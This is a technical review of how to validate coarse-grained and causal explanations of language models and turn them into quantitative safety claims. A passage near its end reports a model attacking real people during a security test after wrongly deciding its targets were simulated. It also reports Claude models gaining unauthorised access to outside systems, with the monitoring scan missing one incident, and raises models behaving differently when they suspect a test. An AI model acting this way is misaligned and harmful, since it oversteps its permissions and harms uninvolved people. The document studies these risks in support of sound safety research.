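Researchers in circuit tracing look for the causal steps behind a particular output, and they run their simplified parts in sequence. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) worked with an 18-layer language model at Anthropic. They trained a more interpretable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks between attention steps that process each token separately. The transcoder represents the MLPs' computation with a small number of active features, many of which people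 can describe in words.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model, in which errors from early layers affect the input to later ones. Comparing its output with the original model's is therefore similar to a Chapman–Kolmogorov test across layers, but with activations instead of a few coarse states.

The two versions of a replacement model provide very different evidence. As Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains, a full replacement model uses the transcoder's outputs as they are. A local replacement model adds back the difference between the transcoder's output and the original's on the prompt under study. If the original attention patterns are also frozen, the local model reproduces the original's activations exactly. This agreement is built in, so it cannot count as evidence that the simplified parts work together.

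The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that, under full replacement, the replacement's most likely next token matches the original's on about 50% of prompts from the Pile, a large collection of text. A small loss at each layer could produce this figure. If each of 18 layers independently preserved the top prediction 96% of the time, the whole network would preserve it 48% of the time.

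*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports much higher agreement. On 50 prompts for each stage of the task it studied, a replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched that model's top prediction on 98.7% of tokens. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 50%, because the prompts were much narrower and the model was different. For a safety claim, the relevant figure would be the agreement on the prompts the claim covers.

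Studies that vary how much of a network they replace generally find that errors build up. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses similar components to imitate what reasoning training adds to a base model. In models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, replacing some layers always changed the output probabilities less than replacing all of them. The paper presents this as a good result because it means the final output doesn't hide larger errors inside the network.

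*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) provides the clearest comparison by depth, using image classifiers. It replaced the MLPs in the last two, five, nine or all twelve layers with transcoders. Replacing the last two hardly affected accuracy. Errors accumulated faster when the replacement extended to early layers and included the vectors representing image patches. When it covered only the single vector used for the final classification, accuracy stayed near its original level even with all twelve layers replaced. But most of the original computation was still running in that case, so the high accuracy is weaker evidence about the simplified parts.

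*DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs in an image generator without correcting any errors. The generator refines each image in four rounds, so errors can build up across rounds as well as layers. On 512 prompts, the images kept their overall composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. Such a replacement might support a claim about what kind of scene the generator produces, but not one about whether a small forbidden symbol appears in the picture.

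A replacement can also match the original network's output without working in the same way. The LessWrong post *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small network whose true steps were known. The transcoder turned a computation with several successive steps into a sum of single steps, which matched the network's behaviour but left out the intermediate stages. The usual training penalty, which favours using few features, can encourage this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would call such a replacement behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful.

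### Closed descriptions of training

Training changes the weights, so a coarse model of it needs coarse states for whole sets of weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training*, proved when such a description is exactly closed. Let $\theta$ be the list of all weights, $F(\theta)$ the direction and speed in which training moves them, and $z=\Pi(\theta)$ a shorter list of quantities calculated from them. A closed equation $\dot z=G(z)$ exists if and only if

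$$D\Pi(\theta)\,F(\theta)\ \text{ is the same for all }\theta\text{ with the same }z$$

The expression on the left is the rate at which $z$ changes. The theorem requires $\Pi$ and $F$ to be smooth. If two networks have the same coarse description, their coarse descriptions must change in the same way. This condition is the continuous-time counterpart of Atay and colleagues' closure condition.

Their simplest example is a network with two weights, $a$ and $w$, trained to make its output, $aw$, equal 2. The output starts at 1 whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 2 and ½, but it initially rises at a rate of 2 in the first case and 4.25 in the second. The output alone therefore isn't a closed description of training. Adding $a^2+w^2$ makes the description closed, but it then uses two numbers to describe two weights, so it provides no compression.

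One test achieved real compression in a network with 240 neurons and 720 parameters, trained on three examples. Each neuron outputs its input if that input is positive, and zero otherwise. Neurons that are active on the same examples form a group, and five averages describe each group. There were three groups, and the resulting 15 numbers predicted the network's outputs during training with an error of about $10^{-13}$, close to the limit of the computer's precision.

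The result holds only until a neuron switches on or off for one of the examples. It also assumes that training uses all the examples at once and changes the weights continuously, whereas large language models are trained on random batches in separate steps. Wang and colleagues don't claim that five averages are enough for the smooth activation functions common in language models.

Another of their results bears on claims about new conditions. The 15 numbers predict the outputs only on the three training examples. An exact and smooth coarse description that determines this kind of network's output for every possible input would generally need at least two numbers per neuron, which is 480 for a network of this size. A description can therefore be perfectly closed for the cases it covers but contain too little information about the others.

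The available evidence for language models is only descriptive. Harrasse and colleagues saved copies of an 8B Llama while training it on 100,000 reasoning examples. Within the first quarter of training, the effective number of regimes rose from 5 to 6 on one mathematics benchmark and from 2 to 9 on another. The transitions were most distinctive around the middle of training and somewhat less so by the end.

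### Tests that nobody seems to have run

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have plotted implied timescales against lag time for states inside a language model, or to have run a Chapman–Kolmogorov test on them over many intervals with error bars for each state. No study appears to have computed cross-validated variational scores for coarse states in language models either, or to have compared predicted and observed mean first-passage times.

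Researchers could run several of these tests on existing data. With Harrasse and colleagues' regime labels, they could count transitions over 2, 5 and 10 sentences and see whether the timescales in the table level off. They could also group the transitions out of each regime by the preceding regime, then repeat both analyses with labels that don't assume a first-order chain. With Kayal and Dashti's matrices, they would only need to run a prediction from layer 3 to layer 33 without correcting it along the way.

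Testing predictions of passage times needs more preparation, because most of the states studied so far describe ordinary reasoning. The closest to a harmful state is the regime in which a model accepts misinformation. A researcher could use the coarse model to predict how many sentences a run will produce before it first enters that regime, and then count them in new runs on new topics.

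## What interventions show that these tests cannot

The tests that chemists use cannot show what causes a language model's behaviour, even if the regimes inside the model pass all of them. Implied timescales, the Chapman–Kolmogorov test and variational scores all use trajectories that the system produced without intervention. They measure how well the present label predicts later ones, and a label can do that perfectly without influencing anything. To test for influence, a researcher has to change the network's activations and see how its behaviour changes.

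### A copy that passes every test

Suppose a network writes out a solution sentence by sentence. It computes a variable S, which is 1 when the sentence is a check and 0 when it is a calculation. S determines what the network writes. The network also stores S in a second place, C, which no later step reads. S changes with the same probabilities as the invented protein, so a check follows a calculation with probability 5% and follows another check with probability 90%.

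A coarse model built on C has the same labels as one built on S, so the two get the same test results. Both have an implied timescale of about 6.2 sentences at every lag, satisfy the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation, and have a VAMP-2 score of 1.72. Earlier labels don't improve either model's predictions. Even a predictor trained on all the activations does no better than one that uses only C, because S and C are always equal.

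Suppose an engineer who wants more checking sets C to 1 during a calculation. According to the model built on C, the network should start checking and have a 90% chance of still checking one sentence later. Instead, it keeps calculating, and the chance that the next sentence is a check is still 5%. Setting S to 1 would have had the predicted effect.

| Detailed state | Does it occur in normal runs? | Chance that the next sentence is a check |
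|---|---|---|
| **S = 0, C = 0** | Yes | 5% |
| **S = 1, C = 1** | Yes | 90% |
| **S = 0, C = 1** | No | 5% |
| **S = 1, C = 0** | No | 90% |

Grouping the four states by S is strongly lumpable, because both states in each group have the same chance of a check next. Grouping them by C isn't, because one state with C = 1 has a 90% chance and the other has a 5% chance. But normal runs never reach the states that would reveal this. According to *Software in the natural world* (2024), strong lumpability implies informational closure. The copy shows that a description can be informationally closed in all the data a network produces by itself without being strongly lumpable once interventions are allowed.

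A description has observational closure if its current values predict its later values in states the network reaches by itself. It has interventional closure if they still do so after someone changes the activations.

Monitoring C works as well as monitoring S as long as the network keeps copying S to C. But nothing depends on C, so a safeguard that worked by changing it would have no effect. Further training could also stop the copying without affecting the network's answers.

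Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness doesn't rule out a copy either, because a model built on C predicts the values of C as well as possible. They separately require a mechanistic explanation to be causal, and the copy shows why this is necessary.

Observational data can still reduce the number of experiments. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) compares grouping images by what they predict about some behaviour with grouping them by what they cause. It proves that the predictive groups may split a causal group but almost never combine images with different effects. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) extends the theorem to other systems and turns it into a procedure in which a researcher intervenes on the predictive groups and merges those with the same effect. In the example, C = 0 and C = 1 start as separate groups because they occur with different sentences,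 and the researcher merges them after the experiment shows that they have the same effect. Exceptions to the theorem require exact coincidences in the probabilities, which someone could build into a system on purpose.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition of interventional closure. They treat both the network and the proposed explanation as causal models, meaning lists of variables with a rule that computes each variable from others. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values, or changes their rules, and leaves the other rules alone. The explanation is a correct abstraction if intervening on the network and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then making the matching intervention on the explanation:

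$$\tau\bigl(\text{Solve}(L_I)\bigr)=\text{Solve}\bigl(H_{\omega(I)}\bigr)$$

Here $L$ is the network, $H$ is the explanation, and $I$ is an intervention on the network. $\text{Solve}$ computes the values of all the variables, $\tau$ translates the network's values into the explanation's, and $\omega$ translates the interventions.

The equation has the same form as the closure condition of Atay and colleagues, with interventions added:

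| | Lumpability | Causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| **Detailed description** | One state of a process | The values of all the network's variables |
| **Simplification** | $\pi$ assigns each state to a group | $\tau$ converts activations into the explanation's variables |
| **Detailed rule** | $\phi$ moves the state forward one step | The network computes its values after the intervention $I$ |
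| **Coarse rule** | $\psi$ moves the group forward one step | The explanation computes its values after $\omega(I)$ |
| **Condition** | $\pi(\phi(x))=\psi(\pi(x))$ | $\tau(\text{Solve}(L_I))=\text{Solve}(H_{\omega(I)})$ |
| **Cases that must agree** | Every detailed state considered | Every intervention considered |
| **Chance** | Allowed, with transition probabilities in place of $\phi$ and $\psi$ | Absent from the version of Geiger and colleagues |
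| **Size of a failure** | The largest gap, $\delta$ | Usually the share of interventions that disagree |

If the only interventions are changes to the input, the condition requires only agreement in normal runs, and the model built on C meets it. A claim that an explanation is a causal abstraction therefore means little without a list of the interventions it covers.

Averaging over interventions can also hide a rare but harmful disagreement, just as averaging over "checking" texts can hide the one that leads to deletion. Geiger and colleagues mention an alternative measure, the largest disagreement, which would suit a "never" claim better.

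*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't locate the explanation's variables inside the network. Locating them requires a stricter version called constructive abstraction. It divides the network's variables into separate blocks, one for each variable in the explanation and one for the variables the explanation ignores. In the example, S would have its own block and C would be among the ignored variables.

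### Interchange interventions

Researchers usually test for causal abstraction by moving activations from one run to another:

1. Match each variable in the explanation with a set of activations in the network.
2. Run the network on two inputs, called the base and the source.
3. Run the base again, but replace the activations matched with one variable by those from the source run.
4. Make the same replacement in the explanation and compare the two answers.
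5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the answers agree, which is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network they built by hand. It takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The proposed explanation is that the network first computes whether the shapes in each pair match and then compares the two results.

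In one example, the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square. Its first pair is equal and its second is not, so the answer is "false". The source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Its first pair is unequal and its second is equal, so the answer is also "false". Replacing the base's decision about the first pair with the source's makes the explanation treat both pairs as unequal, so it now gives "true". If the network also answers "true" after the swap, its answer differs from the one it gave for either input alone, which would be hard to explain if the swapped activations did not represent that decision.

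The unused copy fails this test, but averaging over all pairs could make the failure look mild. If a researcher picks the base and source at random, S has the same value in both for five out of nine pairs, and swapping C correctly changes nothing. The explanation based on C is therefore 56% accurate overall. In the other four out of nine pairs, where the swap should change the answer, its accuracy is zero. Researchers should report the accuracy on those pairs separately.

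### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, proposed a test that looks for changes that should make no difference. An explanation implies that the network could use certain other activations without changing its behaviour. In simplified form, the method works as follows:

1. Write the explanation as a series of steps and match each step with activations.
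2. Choose an input and work out the result of each step.
3. Replace each step's activations with those from another random input for which that step has the same result.
4. Replace all the activations that the explanation treats as irrelevant with those from unrelated inputs.
5. Run the network and compare its prediction error, or loss, with the original.

The usual score is the fraction of the loss recovered,

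$$\frac{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

where $L_{\text{random}}$ is the loss when the correct answers have been shuffled between inputs. A score of 1 means that the replacements did no harm on average. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* reports applications to a small language model that continues repeated patterns and to a network that decides whether brackets are balanced.

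Step 3 is close to a direct test of lumpability, because it exchanges members of the same group and checks whether the outcome changes. Step 4 identifies C as the copy. An explanation based on C treats S as irrelevant, so S receives values from unrelated inputs and the choice between checking and calculating becomes random. An explanation based on S passes, because replacing C has no effect.

A good score, like closure, can be uninformative. If an explanation treats every detail of the input as important, the method can replace almost nothing, so the network behaves as before and the score is good. The score therefore has to be interpreted together with how much the explanation leaves out.

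### When the mapping does the work

Both methods depend on matching variables in the explanation to the right activations. Researchers often use training to find the match. Distributed alignment search, for example, learns a rotation of the activation space and looks for a few rotated coordinates that behave like the chosen variable when swapped.

The more flexible this mapping is, the less a success proves. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly with any network that solves the task, under some technical assumptions. The main two are that different inputs always give different activations, and that some activations at each layer can produce each possible output.

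Activations that identify the input also determine everything the algorithm would compute from it. After a swap, a flexible enough mapping can convert the result into activations that make the network give the algorithm's answer. The mapping itself then performs the algorithm's computation. Similarly, unrestricted functions gave every division of layer 20 a perfect variational score.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings. In their test, a language model reads about two people, say Juana and Kristi, and has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with the other name. The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

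One reply is to test the mapping on different kinds of input. The mappings did well on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the sentences used names that had not appeared in training. An ordinary held-out set is therefore not enough, and the held-out inputs need to differ from the training inputs in a way that wouldn't matter if the network really used the algorithm.

Another reply is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. In the same experiments, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in step with the language model's ability and came close to 100% only after full training. But this restriction could miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues consider the evidence for such variables strong, whereas *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing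 a causal variable this way.

Linear mappings can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example much like the unused copy. A language model outputs "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. An extra neuron encodes whether the subject is a man or a woman, but nothing in the model uses that neuron's output.

Suppose the extra neuron is −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, while the direction that controls the verb is −0.5 for a singular subject and positive for a plural one. A 45-degree rotation amounts to describing the two values by their sum and difference. A researcher takes a sentence about one man, replaces the sum with the one from a sentence about one woman, and rotates back. The sum and difference are now both 0.5, so the verb direction has risen from −0.5 to 0.5 and "is" becomes "are". The rotation created this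 apparent effect of the subject's gender on the verb. The paper reports finding such false features with linear mappings in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

A useful check would be to change only the part that distinguishes the inputs. In this example, changing the extra neuron alone does not affect the verb.

### Several explanations for one network

Even with a strict test and no flexible mapping, more than one explanation can pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check nearly every candidate. One network computed the exclusive-or of two bits using two hidden layers of three neurons. In it, they found 85 circuits, or parts of the network, that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly on their own. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series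 of logic gates.

They also tried the opposite approach, choosing an algorithm first and then looking for it in the network. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match one of them to the activations with perfect interchange accuracy, and each algorithm had at least one such match.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one.

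Méloux and colleagues discuss whether this matters. If the purpose is to predict or control the network, any explanation that lets us do so reliably may be good enough. They also note that the simplest explanation isn't clearly the best, since another might need only one more neuron.

I think the practical way to assess a safety claim is to check whether the surviving explanations disagree about it. If they all imply that the network will not delete the backups, it matters little which one is right. If one implies that the network will delete them when two particular conditions occur together, a researcher should test the network under those conditions.

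Language models have a similar problem, at least for small groups of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the final answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the activations they have when the model answers only the first step. This made three small language models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

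He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each switch the answer. Someone who found only one of these subsets might conclude that its neurons were the mechanism.

Such redundancy can also make an important part look irrelevant. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews the difference between damaging one part of a working run and repairing one part of a damaged run. If two parts can each produce the behaviour alone, damaging either has no effect because the other still works, but repairing either restores the behaviour. If both are necessary, damaging either removes the behaviour, and repairing only one does not restore it. Setting C to 0 in a run with S = 1 is not enough to show that the network ignores C. The engineer also needs to set C to 1 in a run with S = 0, and to change both together.

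The researcher's choices add further variation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices in how researchers find and score circuits, and studies what happens when a company files the resulting explanation with a regulator. The paper finds that its circuits are not functionally interchangeable, so their differences matter. A company should therefore report how its conclusion changes under other reasonable choices, not just the circuit it found first.

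### Activations that the network never produces

An intervention can also create activations that never occur in a normal run, and the network's response to them may reveal little about how it usually works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle. Combining the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the top point gives a point outside the circle, about 41% farther from the centre than the edge is. The paper also reports unnatural activations from three common methods, including distributed alignment search.

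Yavuz describes a test on capital cities in which setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a language model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other questions changed almost nothing, because they had nearly the same values for every question. The model depended on this constant signal, which was unrelated to any particular city, and zero was an abnormal value for it. The zeroing result alone would normally suggest that the neurons contained information about the answer.

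Grant and colleagues construct a case in which an intervention gives the expected answer through a pathway that the network never uses for natural inputs. A small network recognises class A through two units, each of which responds to one kind of A input. A third unit is inactive for every natural input. To turn B inputs into A inputs, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes. The network then classifies both kinds of B input as A, but for one kind, only the third unit is active.

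In an extended version, the same intervention produces the expected answer in some contexts but a third class, C, in others where the unmodified network would not output C. Testing an intervention in one context can therefore miss a harmful effect in another. This also applies to steering methods, such as the nudges that Harrasse and colleagues gave to base models.

Some unnatural activations are harmless. If the change lies in directions that don't affect the rest of the network, the output stays the same. Some important tests also require unnatural activations. S and C are always equal in normal runs, so separating them requires creating a state in which they differ. Grant and colleagues conclude that whether such a state is harmful depends on the claim being tested.

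As a partial remedy, they propose training the mapping to keep altered activations close to natural ones that have the same values of the explanation's variables. In a simulated task, this reduced a measure of the distance between the two from 0.032 to 0.007, with no loss of interchange accuracy. It also improved results on classes not seen in training. They warn that smaller distances reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways but don't eliminate it. Researchers should therefore report the distance, prefer replacement values from real runs over zeros, and repeat the intervention in several contexts.

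### Which tests catch which failures

Interventions can't replace the chemists' tests. A variable may cause the next step and still leave out the memory needed to predict the tenth. An intervention on ordinary inputs also gives no evidence about behaviour that none of those inputs produces.

| What is wrong | What can miss it | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory:** earlier labels affect what happens next | Accuracy at predicting one step ahead | Implied timescales at several lags, Chapman–Kolmogorov tests over several steps, and predictions from longer histories |
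| **An uninformative grouping:** the labels predict almost nothing | Implied timescales and the Chapman–Kolmogorov test | A cross-validated variational score, or a comparison with long-run frequencies |
| **A missing fast component:** slow patterns fill all the available places, as in linear masking | Variational scores, even on held-out data | Predicting each important component separately, or giving the harmful behaviour its own coarse state |
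| **A higher-order trigger:** only a combination of earlier steps matters, as in the exclusive-or process | Any test that compares labels at two times | Longer histories, predictors trained on the full text, and interventions on several earlier steps together |
| **A non-causal copy:** the label follows the cause but has no effect | Every test that uses only normal runs | Interchange interventions in both directions, and causal scrubbing |
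| **Unsampled behaviour:** the harmful case never occurred in the data | Every test on the existing data, including interventions that start from the same inputs | More runs, deliberate searches for the harm, and restarts from just before risky steps |
| **Changed inputs:** the system now receives different prompts or tools | Every test on the old inputs | Repeating the tests and interventions on the new inputs |

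## The argument from a validated coarse model to a safety claim

Suppose a coarse model of a language model has passed all of these tests. A company that lets the language model run commands on its computers wants to claim that fewer than one run in a thousand will delete the backups within 20 steps. The coarse model predicts one run in 5,000. To get from this prediction to the claim, the company has to accept five premises:

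1. The coarse states separate deleting the backups from harmless behaviour.
2. The coarse model's predictions stay within a stated tolerance for all 20 steps.
3. The data contain the transitions that lead to deletion.
4. The company's actual use resembles the test runs.
5. The language model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test.

If all five are true, the real probability is at most the predicted probability plus the tolerance. Most of the chemists' tests are evidence about the tolerance, so the company needs other evidence for the rest.

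### Do the labels separate harm from harmless behaviour?

A coarse state called "editing files" could cover both clearing a temporary folder and deleting the backups. Knowing how often the system enters that state gives only an upper limit on how often it does harm there. The company should make deleting the backups a separate state, since choosing states by a variational score might leave it out.

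One objection is that harm can depend on facts outside the network. In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

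A coarse state such as "attacking a simulated target", based on the model's written reasoning, would have grouped harmless practice with a real attack. The company can avoid this problem by checking whether the backup files still exist. That check works for counting deletions but comes too late to prevent one.

Harmful runs can also be hard to find. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. It missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

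Labelling errors affect the numbers in a safety claim. If a program recognises only half of all deletions, finding none in 3,000 runs is only as informative as finding none in 1,500 runs with a program that recognises them all. A program that wrongly flags one harmless run in a thousand will give a deletion rate of one in a thousand even if the language model never deletes anything, so someone has to check the flagged runs.

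### How prediction errors build up

The tolerance has to cover the whole run, and errors can add up from step to step, as they do across a network's layers. A simple bound on the total error uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes.

Let $P(x,\cdot)$ be the true probabilities of the next label when the system is in detailed state $x$, and $T(a,\cdot)$ the coarse model's probabilities for the label $a$. Suppose that for every detailed state $x$ with label $a$,

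$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}\bigl(P(x,\cdot),\,T(a,\cdot)\bigr)\le\varepsilon$$

Now run the real system and the coarse model side by side from the same label. If two distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, it is possible to draw from both at once so that the results match with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. As long as the labels have matched so far, the same argument applies to the next step, because the condition covers every detailed state the real system could be in. The two sequences therefore match for all $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. An event $E$ that depends only on the labels can come out differently only if the sequences differ, so

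$$\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{real}}(E)-\Pr\nolimits_{\text{coarse}}(E)\bigr|\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With an error of 1% per step, the bound on the total error over 20 steps is $1-0.99^{20}$, or 18%. The true rate of deletions could then be 18% even if the predicted rate is one in 5,000 runs. To keep the total error below one in 1,000, the error per step must be below about one in 20,000.

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves this bound for a broad class of Markov models and shows that no smaller bound holds in general. In a safety version of the paper's example, a coarse model predicts that the system never leaves its safe state, but the real system has a 1% chance of deleting the backups at each step. The one-step predictions are within one percentage point of the truth, yet the chance that the real system has deleted the backups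 after 20 steps is 18%.

### Worst cases and averages

The bound holds only if every detailed state is within $\varepsilon$ of the coarse prediction, but the standard tests measure averages. For example, when the eight-site chain is grouped in pairs, the one-step predictions are right on average but off by 1/6 for a particle on any known site. With $\varepsilon=1/6$, the bound on the error after ten steps is 84%. The actual error in the share of particles in {1,2} is about 11 percentage points, so the bound is very cautious.

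Someone could fairly object that a company making a claim about ordinary use doesn't need a worst case. A version of the same argument uses averages instead. Let $\varepsilon(x)$ be the gap between the true and predicted probabilities at detailed state $x$, and let $X_t$ be the detailed state that a real run has reached after $t$ steps. The chance that the two label sequences first separate at a given step is at most the average gap at that step, so

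$$\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{real}}(E)-\Pr\nolimits_{\text{coarse}}(E)\bigr|\le\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\mathbb{E}\bigl[\varepsilon(X_t)\bigr]$$

If one "checking" text in a million leads straight to deletion, it adds only about 0.002% to this bound over 20 steps, but it would make the worst-case bound useless.

The average must use the absolute size of each gap, so that predictions that are too high don't cancel ones that are too low. In the eight-site chain, the average gap is still 1/6. A researcher could estimate the gaps by taking a sample of saved texts, restarting a language model many times from each one, and comparing the next labels with the coarse prediction. But with 1,000 restarts per text, sampling noise alone can produce gaps of around 1%, which is far too imprecise to support a claim of one in a thousand.

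*Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, by Michel and Siegle (2024), gives a bound that weights each group by how often the coarse model predicts a visit to it. If $\tau(a)$ is the error that one step from group $a$ can add, the total error after $k$ steps is at most

$$e_0+\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\sum_a\pi_j(a)\,\tau(a)$$

Here $e_0$ is the error in the starting distribution and $\pi_j(a)$ is the predicted probability of being in group $a$ after $j$ steps. A group with $\tau(a)=0.5$ that the model visits on one step in a thousand adds only 0.01 to the bound over 20 steps. Calculating $\tau(a)$ requires the detailed transition probabilities and an assumed mix of detailed states within each group. For a language model, the detailed states are all the possible texts, so nobody can calculate $\tau(a)$ exactly.

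The tolerance must hold for every pair of texts in a group, so the way a researcher forms the groups also matters. If 101 texts have chances of leading to deletion of 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, a clustering method that links neighbours could put them all in one group, because each text differs from the next by only one percentage point. Bian and Abate use a similar chain to show that a looser definition of approximate closure, which other researchers had used, gives no useful guarantee. Two states can satisfy that definition for any tolerance above zero and still have two-step probabilities of 0 and 1.

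A claim about a single harm needs only a weaker condition. If each detailed state outside "deletion" has at most probability $h$ of moving there in one step, the chance of deletion within $n$ steps is at most $1-(1-h)^n$, even if the coarse model's other predictions are poor. But sampling can't establish $h$, because it is a maximum over every text that could occur.

### Estimating events too rare to count

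To support a claim that the deletion rate is below one in a thousand, the company can avoid these difficulties by counting deletions over complete runs. If $N$ independent runs contain no deletions, the rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, so 3,000 clean runs are enough. A coarse model becomes more useful when the claimed rate is so low that counting is impractical.

Suppose the claim is about deletion after a warning that the disk is nearly full, and the known path to it has three steps:

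1. After a warning, the language model inspects the backups.
2. It writes a command to delete them.
3. It runs the command without asking anyone.

If each of the three steps has probability 0.01, the whole path has a probability of one in a million. Like the chemists with their short simulations, the company could estimate this by collecting 10,000 examples of the situation before each step. About 100 of each 10,000 would continue along the path, so each estimated probability would have a standard error of about 10% of its value, and their product would have one of about 17%. To get the same precision by counting complete runs, the company would need to see about 33 deletions, which would take roughly 33 million runs instead of 30,000 short pieces.

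Multiplying the probabilities can give the wrong answer if the process has memory, meaning that the next step depends on earlier steps as well as the current one. Suppose most inspections of the backups are routine and very rarely lead to a delete command, but half of those that follow a warning do. If fewer than 2% of inspections follow a warning, the average over all inspections can still be 0.01. The true probability of the path is then $0.01\times0.5\times0.01$, or one in 20,000, so the estimate of one in a million is 50 times too low. More data would not fix this error, because all three estimated probabilities are already correct averages.

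The company can avoid the error by estimating the probability of each step from texts in which the earlier steps have already happened. It would run the language model 10,000 times after a warning, save the 100 or so texts in which the model inspects the backups, and continue each of them 100 times. About half of the continuations would contain a delete command, and continuing these further would show how often the model runs it. Because each continuation starts from the full text, the company no longer has to assume that the next step depends only on the current coarse state. But all the later estimates depend on the same 100 or so texts, so they are less certain than estimates from 10,000 independent texts would be.

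### Paths that nobody has seen

The calculation covers only the path the company knows about. Suppose one warning in 100,000 leads the language model to delete the backups in a single step, perhaps because it runs an old clean-up script. The company's 10,000 runs would probably contain no examples, yet this shortcut is ten times as likely as the three-step path. With no shortcuts in 10,000 runs, the company can only be confident that their rate is below 3 in 10,000. To show by sampling alone that the total rate is below one in a million, it still needs about 3 million runs with no deletions.

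The calculation therefore estimates the risk from a known path but doesn't put an upper limit on the total risk. To turn it into a limit, the company needs a reason the model can't skip steps. For example, the backup system could refuse every delete command that has not passed through a separate approval program. Every failure would then have to include that step, and the company could test the approval program in isolation.

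### Research on rare outputs

Research on estimating rare outputs has begun with much simpler events than deleting backups. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often a random input makes one chosen token the model's top prediction. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight artificial types of input, such as random English words or pieces of computer code. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. To measure them, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. Their estimation methods were limited to 65,536 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to reliably find an example.

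Their most successful approach was importance sampling, which makes the rare behaviour more common in the sample and then corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the ordinary probability of an input and $q(x)$ is its probability in the researcher's sample, the correction weights each example of the behaviour by $p(x)/q(x)$. For instance, if a kind of prompt normally makes up one in a million prompts and the researcher raises its share to one in ten, each harmful response to it counts as 0.00001 of a case.

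This method has to find at least one input that causes the behaviour. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that works without such an input. It splits each activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns $n$ real vectors into $n^2$ artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the chosen token. This treats the two parts as independent, much as the three-step calculation treats its steps. The method beat random sampling but did less well than importance sampling.

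Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other. They found that assuming independence mostly made rare events look too likely. In the backup example, an unjustified assumption of the same kind made deletion look too unlikely, so we can't assume that the error will overstate the risk.

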